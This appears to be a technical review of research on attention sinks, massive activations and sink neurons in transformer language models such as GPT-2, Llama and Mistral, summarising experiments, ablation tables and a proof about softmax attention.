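After these early layers, a few coordinates of the first token's vector are enormous. Researchers call them massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) adopts the definition that a model has them if the largest coordinate in its residual stream exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median size.

Normalization removes the vector's overall size before it reaches an attention head, but preserves the proportions between its coordinates. Suppose two of 4,096 coordinates equal 1,000 and the rest are about 1 in size. Normalization turns the two large coordinates into about 45 and the others into about 0.05. The small coordinates, which hold whatever distinguished one first word from another, then make up only 0.2 percent of the vector's squared length. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani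 and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in Llama 2 7B, where tokens with massive activations had varied vectors before the layer that produces those activations and nearly identical ones afterwards. Each head can therefore learn a key for this one vector that matches its usual queries, and value weights that almost ignore the few large coordinates.

Owen and colleagues tested how much models depend on massive activations by changing them at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero in Llama 2 7B raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.13 to 8,977, but setting them to their average value left it at 5.13. The model evidently needs these activations to be large but doesn't use them to carry information about the text. But in GPT-2, OPT-6.7B and Phi-2, setting them to zero raised perplexity by no more than 0.15.

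### The first-position circuit in GPT-2 small

GPT-2's first MLP layer can identify the first token by reading its position vector, p_1. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced what happens to this vector in GPT-2 small. They used 300 passages of ordinary language, mathematics problems and code, each cut to 40 tokens. They approximated the position signal that leaves the first layer as

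P_i = p_i + MLP(p_i)

At the first position, this is almost exactly what the position vector contributes through the MLP layer alone (cosine similarity above 0.99). It approximates the whole first layer, including attention and normalization, less closely (0.76). Most coordinates of P_1 are close to zero, but coordinates 138, 378 and 447 are each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean.

These coordinates attract attention because of each head's query bias, b_Q. With this bias, the score of source s at destination d is

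S_ds = (W_Q r_d) · k_s / √d_h + b_Q · k_s / √d_h

The second term favors or disfavors a source token equally for every destination. In most heads, the part of the first token's key that comes from P_1 points in much the same direction as b_Q, while the corresponding parts of other tokens' keys point away from it. The bias therefore favors attention to the first token by default, and attention-deactivation and attention-activation neurons could then strengthen or weaken this effect.

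Ran-Milo and colleagues changed one part of this pathway at a time and measured how much attention the tokens in the second half of each passage gave the first token. They averaged over all heads, leaving out the first three layers and the last, where sinks are weaker:

| Change to the model | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Query biases set to zero | 0.251 |
| First position vector replaced with the second | 0.017 |
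| All position vectors removed | 0.099 |
| All MLP layers skipped | 0.283 |
| MLP-processed position signals of the first two tokens swapped | 0.035 |
| Raw position signals of the first two tokens swapped | 0.557 |
| First token's own embedding erased | 0.561 |
| Key weights for coordinates 138, 378 and 447 set to zero | 0.367 |
| Key weights for three random coordinates set to zero | 0.563 |

For comparison, perfectly even attention would give 0.034, because these tokens can attend to between 21 and 40 tokens each.

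Erasing the first token's embedding has almost no effect on the sink, so the sink doesn't depend on which word comes first. Replacing the first position vector with the second eliminates the sink, even though the first token can still attend only to itself. In this model, the causal mask can't produce a sink without the right position vector. The query bias accounts for more than half of the attention to the first token, but without it the token still gets seven times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly, so the rest of the query must favor the first token too. The three large coordinates also explain only part of the effect, since about two thirds of the attention remains when the keys are computed without them.

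At the first token, each swap takes the part of the first MLP layer's output that lies along that token's position direction and turns it toward the second token's. It makes the reverse change at the second token. The sink left the first token when Ran-Milo and colleagues used the processed directions, P_1 and P_2, but stayed when they used the raw directions, p_1 and p_2. They concluded that later layers rely on the processed signal and not on the raw position vector. But if the MLP layer writes little along the raw direction, the raw swap hardly changes anything, so it is a weak control. The processed swap is better evidence for their conclusion, because the sink disappears even though the raw vector p_1 remains in the residual stream at the first token.

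These results also make it more puzzling that GPT-2 can lose its massive activations with almost no increase in perplexity. Perhaps later MLP layers restore them, since Ran-Milo and colleagues observed that those layers process the position vectors in a similar but weaker way. Or GPT-2 may predict text about as well with a weaker sink.

The study treats the first MLP layer as a whole, so it doesn't show how many neurons produce the three large coordinates. Some of GPT-2's early position neurons could contribute, and so could neurons active only at the first position, which the mutual-information test misses.

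### Sink neurons in Llama 2

Researchers have identified individual sink neurons in Llama 2. According to *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon*, the first attention layer marks the first token, and the sink neurons, in the second MLP layer, respond to the mark by writing a very large vector.

To find them, the researchers ranked neurons by the size of what they add to the residual stream at BOS, then set the top candidates to zero. A few neurons proved responsible for most of the vector's length. The same procedure worked in three other models (layers are numbered from zero):

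| Model | Layer | Sink neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 2 | 7003 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 7890, 10411 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1 | 198, 2427 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 1 | 7310, 8572 |

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, found neuron 7890 in a different way, by looking for neurons in Llama 2 7B with exceptionally large input weights. It responds strongly to the first token and hardly at all to later ones. Most of its output weights are near zero, but a few are very large, so it writes almost entirely to a few coordinates, including 2533.

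A single neuron can have such a large effect partly because of how neurons in Llama models work. Each has two sets of input weights, and its activation is a product:

activation = SiLU(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x)

SiLU is a smooth curve that suppresses negative inputs and leaves large positive ones nearly unchanged. If w_gate and w_up point in the same direction, the activation grows roughly with the square of the match, so a token that matches twice as well produces four times the activation. Sun and colleagues found that the relevant weights in Llama 2 7B are indeed closely aligned. Each of the large coordinates is approximately

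λ (u · x)²

where x is the normalized input, u is a direction of length 1 and λ is a constant specific to the coordinate. The direction u is nearly the same for all of them, which explains why the large coordinates appear together and in fixed proportions.

Neuron 912 in the first MLP layer also detects the mark. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon* reports that the neuron's gate weights perfectly separate the vectors of first tokens from those of later tokens. The paper doesn't report what happens to the sink when this neuron is removed, so the neuron may help to trigger the sink neurons, or it may just respond to the same mark.

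### How Llama 2 detects the first token

Llama models have no position vectors, so the first token stands out only because it can attend only to itself. Each head's output for this token is therefore W_O W_V r, where r is the token's normalized vector. The first attention layer thus applies the same linear function to the first token of every text, and training can shape this function so that its output activates the sink neurons.

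Almost any token can serve as a resting place for attention if it comes first. When Sun and colleagues put each item of Llama 2 7B's vocabulary in first position, 31,887 out of 32,000 developed massive activations. The share was at least 98 percent in all seven Llama and Qwen models they tested. Most of the exceptions were characters that rarely appeared in the training data.

A head can't mark the first token just by copying something from it, because later tokens also receive information from the tokens they attend to. If every word supplied the mark, every token would end up with it. In Llama 2, different heads seem to handle different groups of words. The study of repeated tokens found that first-layer heads tend not to attend from a token to itself, and that for many words the output of a single head was enough to produce the mark. Which head did this depended on the word.

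This suggests how the mark works. Suppose one head handles a group of words that includes "Com". In the middle of a text, "Com" can attend to words outside the group, which don't supply the mark through this head. At the start of a text, it has to attend to itself, and the head adds the mark. The researchers tested inputs of two tokens from the same group, such as "Sch Com", without BOS. Both tokens developed unusually long vectors, with lengths of 18.4 and 16.5. The second token apparently received the mark too, because it had no words outside its group to attend to.

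Li and colleagues showed more directly that whether a token becomes a sink depends on what it can attend to. When they blocked a token ten places after the start of the text from attending to anything before it, it became a new sink. They also created a sink there without changing the mask, by enlarging the difference between the token's attention output and the average output. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not create a sink, so the output has to be far from the average, not just longer. This happens naturally when a token doesn't mix information from many others.

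Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, measured this mixing in Llama 3.1 8B without a BOS token. The average length of the first layer's attention output was 0.87 at the first token, 0.82 at the second and 0.59 at the 65th. They explain the decline with a simple model in which every value vector has length 1 and any two have an expected dot product of α². If a token gives the others attention weights p_i, the expected squared length of its output is

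α² + (1 − α²) Σ p_i²

The sum is 1 for the first token and shrinks as attention spreads out. But the outputs for the first two tokens differ in length by only 6 percent, so length alone distinguishes them poorly. The direction of the output probably matters more, as experiments by Li and colleagues also suggest.

Not every model detects the first token in this way. Peng and colleagues removed BOS and counted the heads that gave the first token more than 30 percent of their attention:

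| Model | With BOS | Without BOS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all layers | 93.7% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without the first two layers | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, all layers | 87.5% | 1.9% |

Llama 3.1 turns whatever token comes first into a sink within two layers, while Mistral's sink depends on BOS. Peng and colleagues attribute Mistral's dependence on BOS to sliding-window attention, which lets each token attend only to a fixed number of recent ones, so later tokens can't attend to BOS directly. They didn't test this explanation by training models with and without the sliding window. Their conclusion that Mistral never develops a positional sink is hard to reconcile with the study of repeated tokens, which found that ordinary words can trigger sink neurons in an earlier Mistral model if repeated often enough. The two Mistral versions may differ, or Mistral may have a weak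 form of the Llama mechanism that a single first word doesn't activate.

### Why repeated words look like first tokens

When users ask a language model to repeat one word many times, it sometimes drifts into unrelated text. The study that identified the sink neurons set out to explain this failure. In Llama 2, the vectors of the repeated tokens grow longer as the repetition continues, until they are about as long as the BOS vector. The later repeated tokens then attract as much attention as a true first token. Setting the sink neurons to zero greatly shortens both the BOS vector and the vectors of the repeated tokens.

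A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, and a weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector. So if a token can attend only to copies of itself, its attention output is exactly the same as if it were alone. Rotary encoding doesn't change this, because it changes queries and keys but not values.

Any text before the repetition makes a difference at first, but its influence fades. Suppose BOS comes before n copies of a word, and its score is higher than theirs by 6. BOS then receives

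exp(6) / (exp(6) + n)

of the attention. This is 80 percent after 100 copies, 29 percent after 1,000 and 9 percent after 4,000. The study proves a general version of this argument. If a fixed opening precedes n copies of a token, the vector of the last copy approaches that of the token on its own as n grows. The proof covers any position encoding that affects only queries and keys and stays within bounds, as rotary encoding does.

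Producing a sink took about 450 repetitions in Llama 1, 1,000 in Llama 2, 1,200 in Mistral and 4,000 in Llama 3. Some words, including "dust", never produced one in Llama 2, so other factors must also matter.

Sink neurons in these models therefore respond to evidence that a token has nothing different from itself to attend to, and are not position neurons in the strict sense. In ordinary text, this is almost always because the token comes first, but a long repetition can produce the same evidence at position 1,000. GPT-2 should be less prone to this error because its position vectors make the values of repeated words differ, and because its first-position signal comes from p_1, which no later token has.

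The researchers prevented the false sinks in Llama 2 by changing a single neuron. They recorded the activation of neuron 7890 at the second token and used that value for all later tokens. This stopped repeated words from becoming sinks, and scores on five standard benchmarks changed by less than one percentage point. Changes in this neuron's activation after the first position therefore seem to matter little for the model's performance.

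Punctuation can also trigger the mechanism. Sun and colleagues found that in early layers, periods and line breaks attend strongly to themselves even when many other tokens are available. Their attention outputs then resemble those of first tokens, and they too can develop massive activations.

### Does the sink begin in a single layer?

The experiments on sink neurons measured the length of the first token's vector, but *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) also measured attention. In Llama 3 8B, the researchers deleted only what the first MLP layer adds to the BOS token. Normally, 85 to 100 percent of heads in the affected layers give BOS at least 30 percent of their attention, but after the deletion none did. The BOS vector, which is normally at least a hundred times as long as other tokens' vectors, also stayed within twice their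 length. The first MLP layer's contribution to BOS was therefore necessary for the sink.

Other models build the vector in stages. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that more than one layer adds massive activations. Deleting the contribution of any one of these layers only partly reversed the effect of these activations on the model's vectors, while deleting all of their contributions removed it.

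*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang et al., 2026) argues that massive activations always originate in one layer that varies by model: layer 2 in Mistral 7B, layer 4 in Qwen2.5 7B and layer 7 in Qwen3 4B. The paper attributes part of the effect to the normalization step before the MLP layer, which multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. In Qwen3 4B, the first token's vector is concentrated in coordinates with large factors, so normalization amplifies it more than other tokens' vectors. The MLP layer then amplifies it much further.

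Shi and colleagues' own ablations only partly fit this account. When they removed the MLP layer in question from Qwen3 4B, the first token still developed a very large vector in the middle layers, although it faded later. When they removed the normalization step, the vector lasted but was much smaller. They also observed a sink in the attention heads of layer 7, which run before that layer's MLP. Earlier layers must therefore have already made the first token distinctive, though the vector may grow most in the layer they identify.

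The studies also differ on which layer produces the sink in the Llama 3 family. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the sink by intervening in the first layer, the study of repeated tokens located the sink neurons in the second, and Shi and colleagues place the origin in layer 6 of Llama 3.1 8B. These are slightly different models, but Peng and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B also produces the characteristic vector within two layers. The disagreement probably comes more from how each group defines the start of a massive activation. A layer can be necessary for the sink even if a later layer lengthens the vector more.

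### BOS neurons in GPT-2 medium

Before any of these studies, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that may be related. They expected the neurons with the largest weights in GPT-2 medium to be important, but most of these activated at BOS. The researchers called them "relatively uninteresting" and turned to the neuron with the 15th largest weights, an entropy neuron. They counted 105 BOS neurons in all.

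Neurons with large weights that activate at BOS are what we would expect if GPT-2 medium writes its sink vector through many neurons at once. But a neuron can activate at BOS without helping to make BOS a sink. Gurnee and colleagues don't report where these neurons write or what effect removing them has. To find out, researchers could measure how much each neuron contributes to the largest coordinates of the BOS vector, then ablate the whole group and see whether later heads stop attending to BOS.

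It is also unclear how well BOS neurons recur across training runs. The correlations between models left out BOS tokens, so any match must come from the neurons' weaker activity elsewhere in the text. The evidence that sink neurons recur comes from different models, not from retraining the same model with a new seed. A few early neurons serve this function in both Llama and Mistral models, but that doesn't show that every training run would produce them.

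## What decides when a head is switched off?

A head can switch off by attending to the first token, but a head that always did this would be useless, so something has to determine at each token whether the head is on or off. The switching has a structural effect, but its trigger could be either structural, such as a position in the sequence, or semantic, such as a word or a kind of document.

A head might be off by default, in which case BOS outscores the other tokens most of the time, and a trigger has to lower the BOS score or raise another token's to switch the head on. It might instead be on by default, in which case something such as an attention-deactivation neuron has to raise the BOS score to switch it off.

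A head that gives BOS 95 percent of its attention may have been switched off, or it may rest there by default, and attention weights alone can't show which. If the suspected trigger is removed, a head that was switched off should start attending to other tokens, while one that rests by default should stay on BOS. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted their main example neuron's contribution to a head, attention to BOS fell, so the neuron was helping to switch the head off. But this doesn't show that the head would have been fully active without the neuron. Query biases in GPT-2 small already pull most heads toward the first token, so deactivation neurons may mainly adjust heads that would be resting anyway.

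### Heads that wake on a trigger

In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer transformer with a single head on an artificial task. Each sequence starts with BOS. After any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character is a copy of the one before the trigger. All other characters are drawn at random according to how often each follows the previous character in Shakespeare.

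The trained head attended to the preceding character when the current one was a trigger, and to BOS otherwise. Setting the head's output to zero ruined the copying but did not affect the other predictions. The MLP layer handled those predictions, which were close to random without it.

Guo and colleagues also explain why training pushes the head toward BOS. When the MLP layer already predicts the next character correctly, anything the head adds from earlier characters makes the prediction worse. Training therefore raises the score of BOS, which reduces the head's openness (the share of attention left for other tokens). In a simplified version of the model, this score grows like ½ log t, where t is training time, so its exponential grows like the square root of t. Once openness is small, halving it therefore requires quadrupling the training time. Heavy attention to BOS also pushes its value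 toward a vector that adds the same amount to every possible next character, which leaves the prediction unchanged. Attending to BOS then does less harm, so training favors it more.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, by Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, describes a first-layer head in Gemma 7B that behaves much like this one. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to BOS otherwise. Among the tokens in their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and BOS the shortest, so the head adds a lot when it attends to the apostrophe and little when it attends to BOS.

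The apostrophe must activate this first-layer head through its own key, which gets a higher attention score than BOS when the apostrophe is the previous token. The query can't be the trigger, because in the first layer it depends only on the current token and so contains no information about whether an apostrophe came before. No neuron can switch the head either, because the head reads the residual stream before the first MLP layer writes to it.

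Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama 2 7B (head 25 in layer 16) with a broader trigger. It is active on code from GitHub and inactive on Wikipedia articles. Setting its output to zero made the model's predictions much worse on code but barely affected them on the articles. The trigger therefore seems to be semantic, but "code" describes it only loosely, because code differs from prose in punctuation, indentation and repetition, and the experiment doesn't show which of these matters. The researchers chose this head because its behavior was easy to interpret, and say that other heads may have subtler triggers.

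They also have some evidence that heads are switched off by default. They added 128 random tokens, one at a time, to the end of a short text and recorded the attention scores in layer 24 of OLMo-7B, an open model with no BOS token. The last token's score for the first token varied much less than its scores for most other tokens. If neurons often switched these heads off by raising the first token's score, that score should have varied more. However, a neuron that responds only to certain contexts might never have activated on this one short text.

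### What information does switching require?

Experiments with gates give a more general answer. A gate is an added component that multiplies a head's output by a learned number, so the model can turn the head off without using BOS. If adding a type of gate makes the sink disappear, that gate's input probably contains the information that the sink depended on.

Sun and colleagues found that gates computed from the current residual stream reduced the sink rate to 6.4 percent, compared with 41.3 percent for gates that were the same for every input. Gates computed only from the token's position or its initial vector also left strong sinks. So neither the position nor the identity of the current token is enough to explain when heads are switched off. The apostrophe head fits this result, because a gate computed only from the current token's initial vector couldn't detect a preceding apostrophe.

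Heads also need to switch separately. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes an experiment by Qiu and colleagues in which a separate gate for each head reduced attention to the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. When all heads shared one gate value, the first token still received 30.1 percent of attention.

### Resting as a limit on mixing

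Barbero and colleagues propose that heads resting on BOS benefit the model as a whole by slowing the mixing of information between tokens. Every attention layer adds to this mixing, and after many layers the tokens' vectors may become too similar to be useful.

Their argument concerns how much a small change to token i can affect the final vector of token j. In a model with D layers, this influence is at most

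C^D × Σ (product of the attention weights along each path from i to j)

C limits how much any layer can magnify a change, and the sum covers every path information can take from i to j. The weight at each step is the sum of the attention weights over heads, plus a term for information that stays at its own token. Suppose a path crosses between tokens three times. If heads move 90 percent of their attention to BOS, and each of these three weights shrinks to a tenth of its value, the path contributes a thousandth as much. The bound treats attention weights as fixed, although changing a word can also change where heads attend.

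To test the idea, the researchers changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread through the model's vectors. It spread much more when they left out BOS. But removing BOS can damage a model in other ways. In a small model that they had trained with BOS always first, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The wider spread in Gemma may therefore be partly due to such damage.

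The explanation also predicts stronger sinks in larger models. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that give BOS more than 80 percent of their attention rises from 46 percent in the 8B model to 73 percent in the 70B model and 78 percent in the 405B model. But larger models also have many more heads, so each head may be useful on fewer tokens. Barbero and colleagues avoided this problem by training models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the training passages. Sinks hardly appeared with passages of 128 tokens and became much more common with longer ones, although all the models reached a similar loss.

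If sinks limit mixing, a model with another way to limit it should rely on them less. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that after further training that encouraged GPT-2 to use few attention connections, attention to BOS was close to zero from layer 5 onward. This result would also make sense if heads switched off only because they had nothing useful to contribute, since a model that can drop connections doesn't need BOS to switch heads off.

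The two explanations are compatible. Over-mixing may explain why a model benefits from having many heads switched off, but we can't use it to predict which text will activate a particular head. To predict that, we need to know what the head contributes when it is active.

### Removing heads that mostly rest

If resting heads do nothing, a model should work without them. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested this in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They compared 12 scores for how inactive a head is. Six measured attention to the first token, how concentrated attention was, the length of the first token's value vector, the average length of all value vectors, the length of the head's output at the last token, and the average length of its output over all tokens. The other six divided each of these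 by the average for the head's layer.

For each new input, the researchers scored every head, set the outputs of the most inactive ones to zero and measured accuracy on MMLU. On average, they could remove more than 12 percent of heads while keeping accuracy within 1 percent of the original. The best score was usually the average length of a head's output vector relative to the layer, which ranked first in 8 models and in the top three in 13. A score based only on attention to the first token would have missed more than 7 percent of the inactive heads, partly because an inactive head can also direct its attention to other sink tokens.

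The result confirms that many heads add little on any given input, though this is unsurprising, since removing a very short vector changes little. The selection changes with each input, so a head that is inactive on a history question may be essential on a mathematics question.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed heads permanently. They first removed one head at a time from three models and found that heads with high average attention to BOS could go with almost no effect on MMLU. They then removed many such heads together, sparing the first and last layers. The table shows average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks and perplexity on Wikipedia text, before and after:

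| Model | Pruning ratio | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 64.8% → 64.1% | 10.21 → 11.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 64.9% → 64.3% | 17.31 → 19.87 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 71.6% → 69.4% | 10.18 → 13.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 67.3% → 63.1% | 7.71 → 20.55 |

Accuracy held up fairly well, but perplexity nearly tripled in Llama-3.1-8B, and its MMLU score fell from 65.3 to 52.4 percent. As a group, these heads evidently do something useful, even though removing any one of them barely affects the model. This may be partly because they are active on text unlike the MMLU questions that Sok and colleagues used to score them. Llama 2's code head, for example, might appear inactive on history questions.

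Backup heads could also make single removals look harmless. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had to alter about 3 to 10 percent of the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku to change the model's behavior. When they held the remaining heads' attention fixed, altering fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, a later head often starts.

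An average can also hide a few tokens where a head is essential. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave Gemma-2 9B false sums such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", from which the model learned to add one to every answer. Six heads carried this rule to the new sum by attending from its equals sign to the answers in earlier examples. Replacing those heads' outputs with their outputs on ordinary sums reduced accuracy on the altered task from 86 percent to zero. If heads like these attend mostly to BOS at every token except the equals sign, their average attention to BOS will be high even though the task depends on them.

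Neither removal study can show why a head is inactive at a particular token. The head might give BOS most of its attention because the context contained nothing relevant to it, because a neuron switched it off, or because it had only weak evidence to pass on.

### Resting by degrees

Under the last possibility, attention to BOS can be useful at intermediate levels, not just when a head is fully open or closed. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) studied small transformers that predict the next symbol in artificial sequences. If an induction head has found only one or two earlier matches for the latest symbols, copying the frequencies of what followed those matches would be overconfident. Statisticians correct for this by smoothing, which adds a small imaginary count to every possible outcome.

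D'Angelo and colleagues proved that attention to BOS can supply this count. If we ignore partial matches, the predicted probability of symbol m is

p(m) = (c/V + N_m) / (c + N)

Here V is the number of possible symbols, N is the number of earlier matches and N_m is the number of those followed by m. The constant c is the total imaginary count, equal to exp(κ − β), where κ is the score of BOS and β is the score of a match. The share of attention on BOS is c / (c + N), so it falls gradually as matches accumulate. With four symbols and c = 4, for example:

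| Earlier matches | Followed by A | Attention to BOS | Predicted probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 25% |
| 4 | 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 36 | 27 | 10% | 70% |

A followed 75 percent of the time in the last two rows, but the prediction approaches that figure only as evidence grows. When the researchers trained transformers on sequences for which this kind of smoothing is optimal, the models with a BOS token learned to match the optimal predictions.

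In this construction, the score of BOS is constant, so the head is inactive by default and matches in the text gradually activate it. BOS still contributes an equal probability for every symbol. In language models, the BOS value is often close to zero, so the same attention pattern would weaken the head's output and leave more of the prediction to other components. That could serve a similar purpose, but the experiments used only artificial sequences and don't show that language models do this.

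### Looking for the triggers inside the model

Knowing that a head responds to code or apostrophes doesn't tell us which internal signal switches it. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues wrote in *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 update from Anthropic, that their biggest remaining question was why models attend where they do. Kamath and colleagues then developed a method to address this question. They break down the residual stream at the query and key tokens into learned features, and write the attention score as a sum of contributions from pairs of features, plus terms for biases and for whatever the features leave out.

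In Claude 3.5 Haiku, some heads that help answer multiple-choice questions have a query bias that favors tokens marked as a correct answer. They always tend to attend to these tokens, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Like the apostrophe head, they are always ready, and the right key activates them.

Semantic features on the query side can also reduce a head's attention to a particular token. When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, certain heads attend from the color to "banana" if the two agree. Kamath and colleagues suppressed a "yellow" feature in these heads' queries and added a "red" one. The heads then attended to "banana" less, other heads that detect disagreement attended to it more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". But they don't report whether the freed attention went to BOS, and none of their examples identifies a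 query feature that raises or lowers the score of BOS.

Their method could be used to search for one. In a model without rotary encoding, a head's BOS key is the same in every prompt, so each query feature adds to BOS's score in proportion to its activation. Researchers could rank features by this effect, much as Gurnee and colleagues ranked neurons. However, a head is switched off only if BOS scores higher than the other tokens, and the method explains each score separately, not how the scores compete. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) list this as an open problem in *HeadVis*. They point out that a head could follow the rule "attend to A if present, otherwise B" just by scoring A higher, but they don't know how often heads do this.

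Luger and colleagues also give a reason to distrust simple descriptions of triggers. One of the heads that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to measure line length also has two unrelated functions. It connects the parts of long words that the model splits into several tokens, and it connects the two halves of a year, though the connection is strong only for years from 1000 to 1986. A researcher who had studied only line breaks would have concluded the head was idle on most text.

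Nobody seems to have cataloged the texts on which attention-deactivation neurons activate. Gurnee and colleagues didn't describe what activates their six examples of activation and deactivation neurons. Automated descriptions of neurons may not provide this information either. *ADAG* (2026), which traces what influences neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, found that most of the influence on neurons in later layers came from the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, but left BOS out of its descriptions of their inputs.

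A first catalog could start with those six neurons. Researchers could collect passages across each neuron's full range of activation, since the strongest examples alone might suggest too narrow a trigger. A neuron's trigger would be semantic if it activated mainly in certain kinds of text or after certain words, and structural if it activated at certain positions whatever the text. For each passage, they could delete the neuron's contribution to the head and check whether the head switches on. If it stays off, something else is keeping it off.

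## Does the architecture force these neurons to appear?

The claim that transformers are bound to develop attention-deactivation neurons combines four claims, each stronger than the last:

- Attention heads need a way to do nothing.
- A softmax head can do nothing only by attending to a sink.
- MLP neurons have to control how much attention the sink gets.
- Single neurons have to do this, not many neurons acting together.

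### Do heads need a way to do nothing?

There is a theoretical argument that the architecture forces these neurons to appear. In the simplified data model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), each input contains one of several possible signals, and the best attention layer has a separate head for each. Heads that don't match the current signal add noise. Only attention can remove this noise, by switching those heads off. Giving each head a fixed output weight helps only partly, because the weight can't adapt to the input.

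Trained models also use the option of reducing attention's output. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added gates that multiply the output of attention by learned numbers, and training pushed many of these numbers close to zero. Fu and colleagues measured the average openness of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, in a model with gates, and in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has a built-in substitute for the sink. Many heads were mostly closed in all three.

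However, a head may not need to output zero. Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, distinguish a hard switch, where the head adds nothing, from a soft switch, where it only stops moving information between tokens. A head can make a soft switch by attending only to the current token, so that it acts like a small MLP layer. They found that 6 percent of heads in GPT-2 medium, 0.6 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and 9.5 percent in Gemma 7B keep at least 40 percent of their attention on the current token. If switching heads off helps because it limits mixing between tokens, a soft switch would be enough.

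### A proof that softmax can require a sink

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that a head that must sometimes output zero needs a sink to do so. The proof uses an artificial task modeled on heads like the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, which are active when a trigger appears and inactive otherwise.

Each input is a sequence of vectors that starts with BOS and contains one trigger at a random later position. Three coordinates mark whether a token is BOS, the trigger or an ordinary token. At least two more coordinates hold random content, except at BOS, where they are zero. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all vectors after BOS, up to and including the trigger's. It must output zero everywhere else.

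The theorem covers models with a single softmax attention layer. For any small positive ε and δ, there is an error threshold such that every model whose worst error is below it has a strong sink. With probability at least 1 − δ, such a model gives BOS at least 1 − ε of the attention at every position except the trigger.

The proof assumes that an accurate model has no such sink and derives a contradiction. Let V be the product of the output and value matrices, so attending to a token z with weight α contributes αVz.

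1. BOS can attend only to itself and must output zero, so V must map BOS almost to zero.
2. In a text that contains only BOS and an ordinary token z, the output at z must be almost zero, so αVz must be too. Adding more tokens to a text can only lower α. From this, Ran-Milo shows that in longer texts each ordinary token's contribution must also be tiny by itself, so the model can't rely on contributions canceling out.
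3. If ordinary tokens still get a substantial share of the attention, V must almost erase them. This must happen for many possible tokens, including two, z and z′, with clearly different content.
4. Now put a trigger t after each of them. The correct outputs are (z + t)/2 and (z′ + t)/2. But because V erases both z and z′, the model's two outputs are almost exact multiples of the same vector, Vt. Ran-Milo chooses z and z′ so that their difference points partly in another direction, which the model therefore can't reproduce.

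V would have to preserve a token's content for the trigger and erase it for every other position. Since V is the same in both cases, only the attention weights can produce this difference.

The proof works for any attention weights whose sum never falls below some positive amount, provided that adding a token never increases another token's weight. It therefore doesn't depend on softmax's exponentials.

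Without that minimum, the sink is unnecessary. Ran-Milo constructs a head with ReLU attention, whose weights for positions d > 1 are

A_ds = ReLU(q_d · k_s) / (d − 1)

The query reads the trigger coordinate, and the key reads the coordinates that mark the trigger and ordinary tokens. The product q_d · k_s is therefore 1 if the destination is the trigger and the source is not BOS, and 0 otherwise. If the trigger is at position 5, the four tokens after BOS each get a weight of 1/4, which gives the required average. At all other positions, the weights and the output are zero. In Ran-Milo's experiments on sequences of 16 tokens, trained softmax models developed strong sinks, but ReLU models didn't.

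### What the theorem leaves open

Ran-Milo's models contain no MLP neurons. The head switches itself on or off by reading the trigger coordinate through its own query weights. Ran-Milo notes that in a real model an MLP layer could easily write this kind of trigger into the residual stream, but a token's initial vector or an earlier head could also supply it. So the theorem supports the claim that some heads need a sink, but its models show that neurons don't have to control the sink.

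The theorem also applies only when the error is close to zero, and a language model may still perform well if a resting head adds a little noise. For models with several layers, Ran-Milo proved only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. In a trained model with four layers and four heads per layer, one head gave BOS almost no attention at any position, although the model solved the task.

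Súkeník and colleagues object to another assumption. In Ran-Milo's task, any two tokens that can occur together can also occur at positions 2 and 3. The proof needs this for its short texts. But in the deeper layers of a language model, a token's vector reflects its context, so vectors found at position 500 may never occur at position 2.

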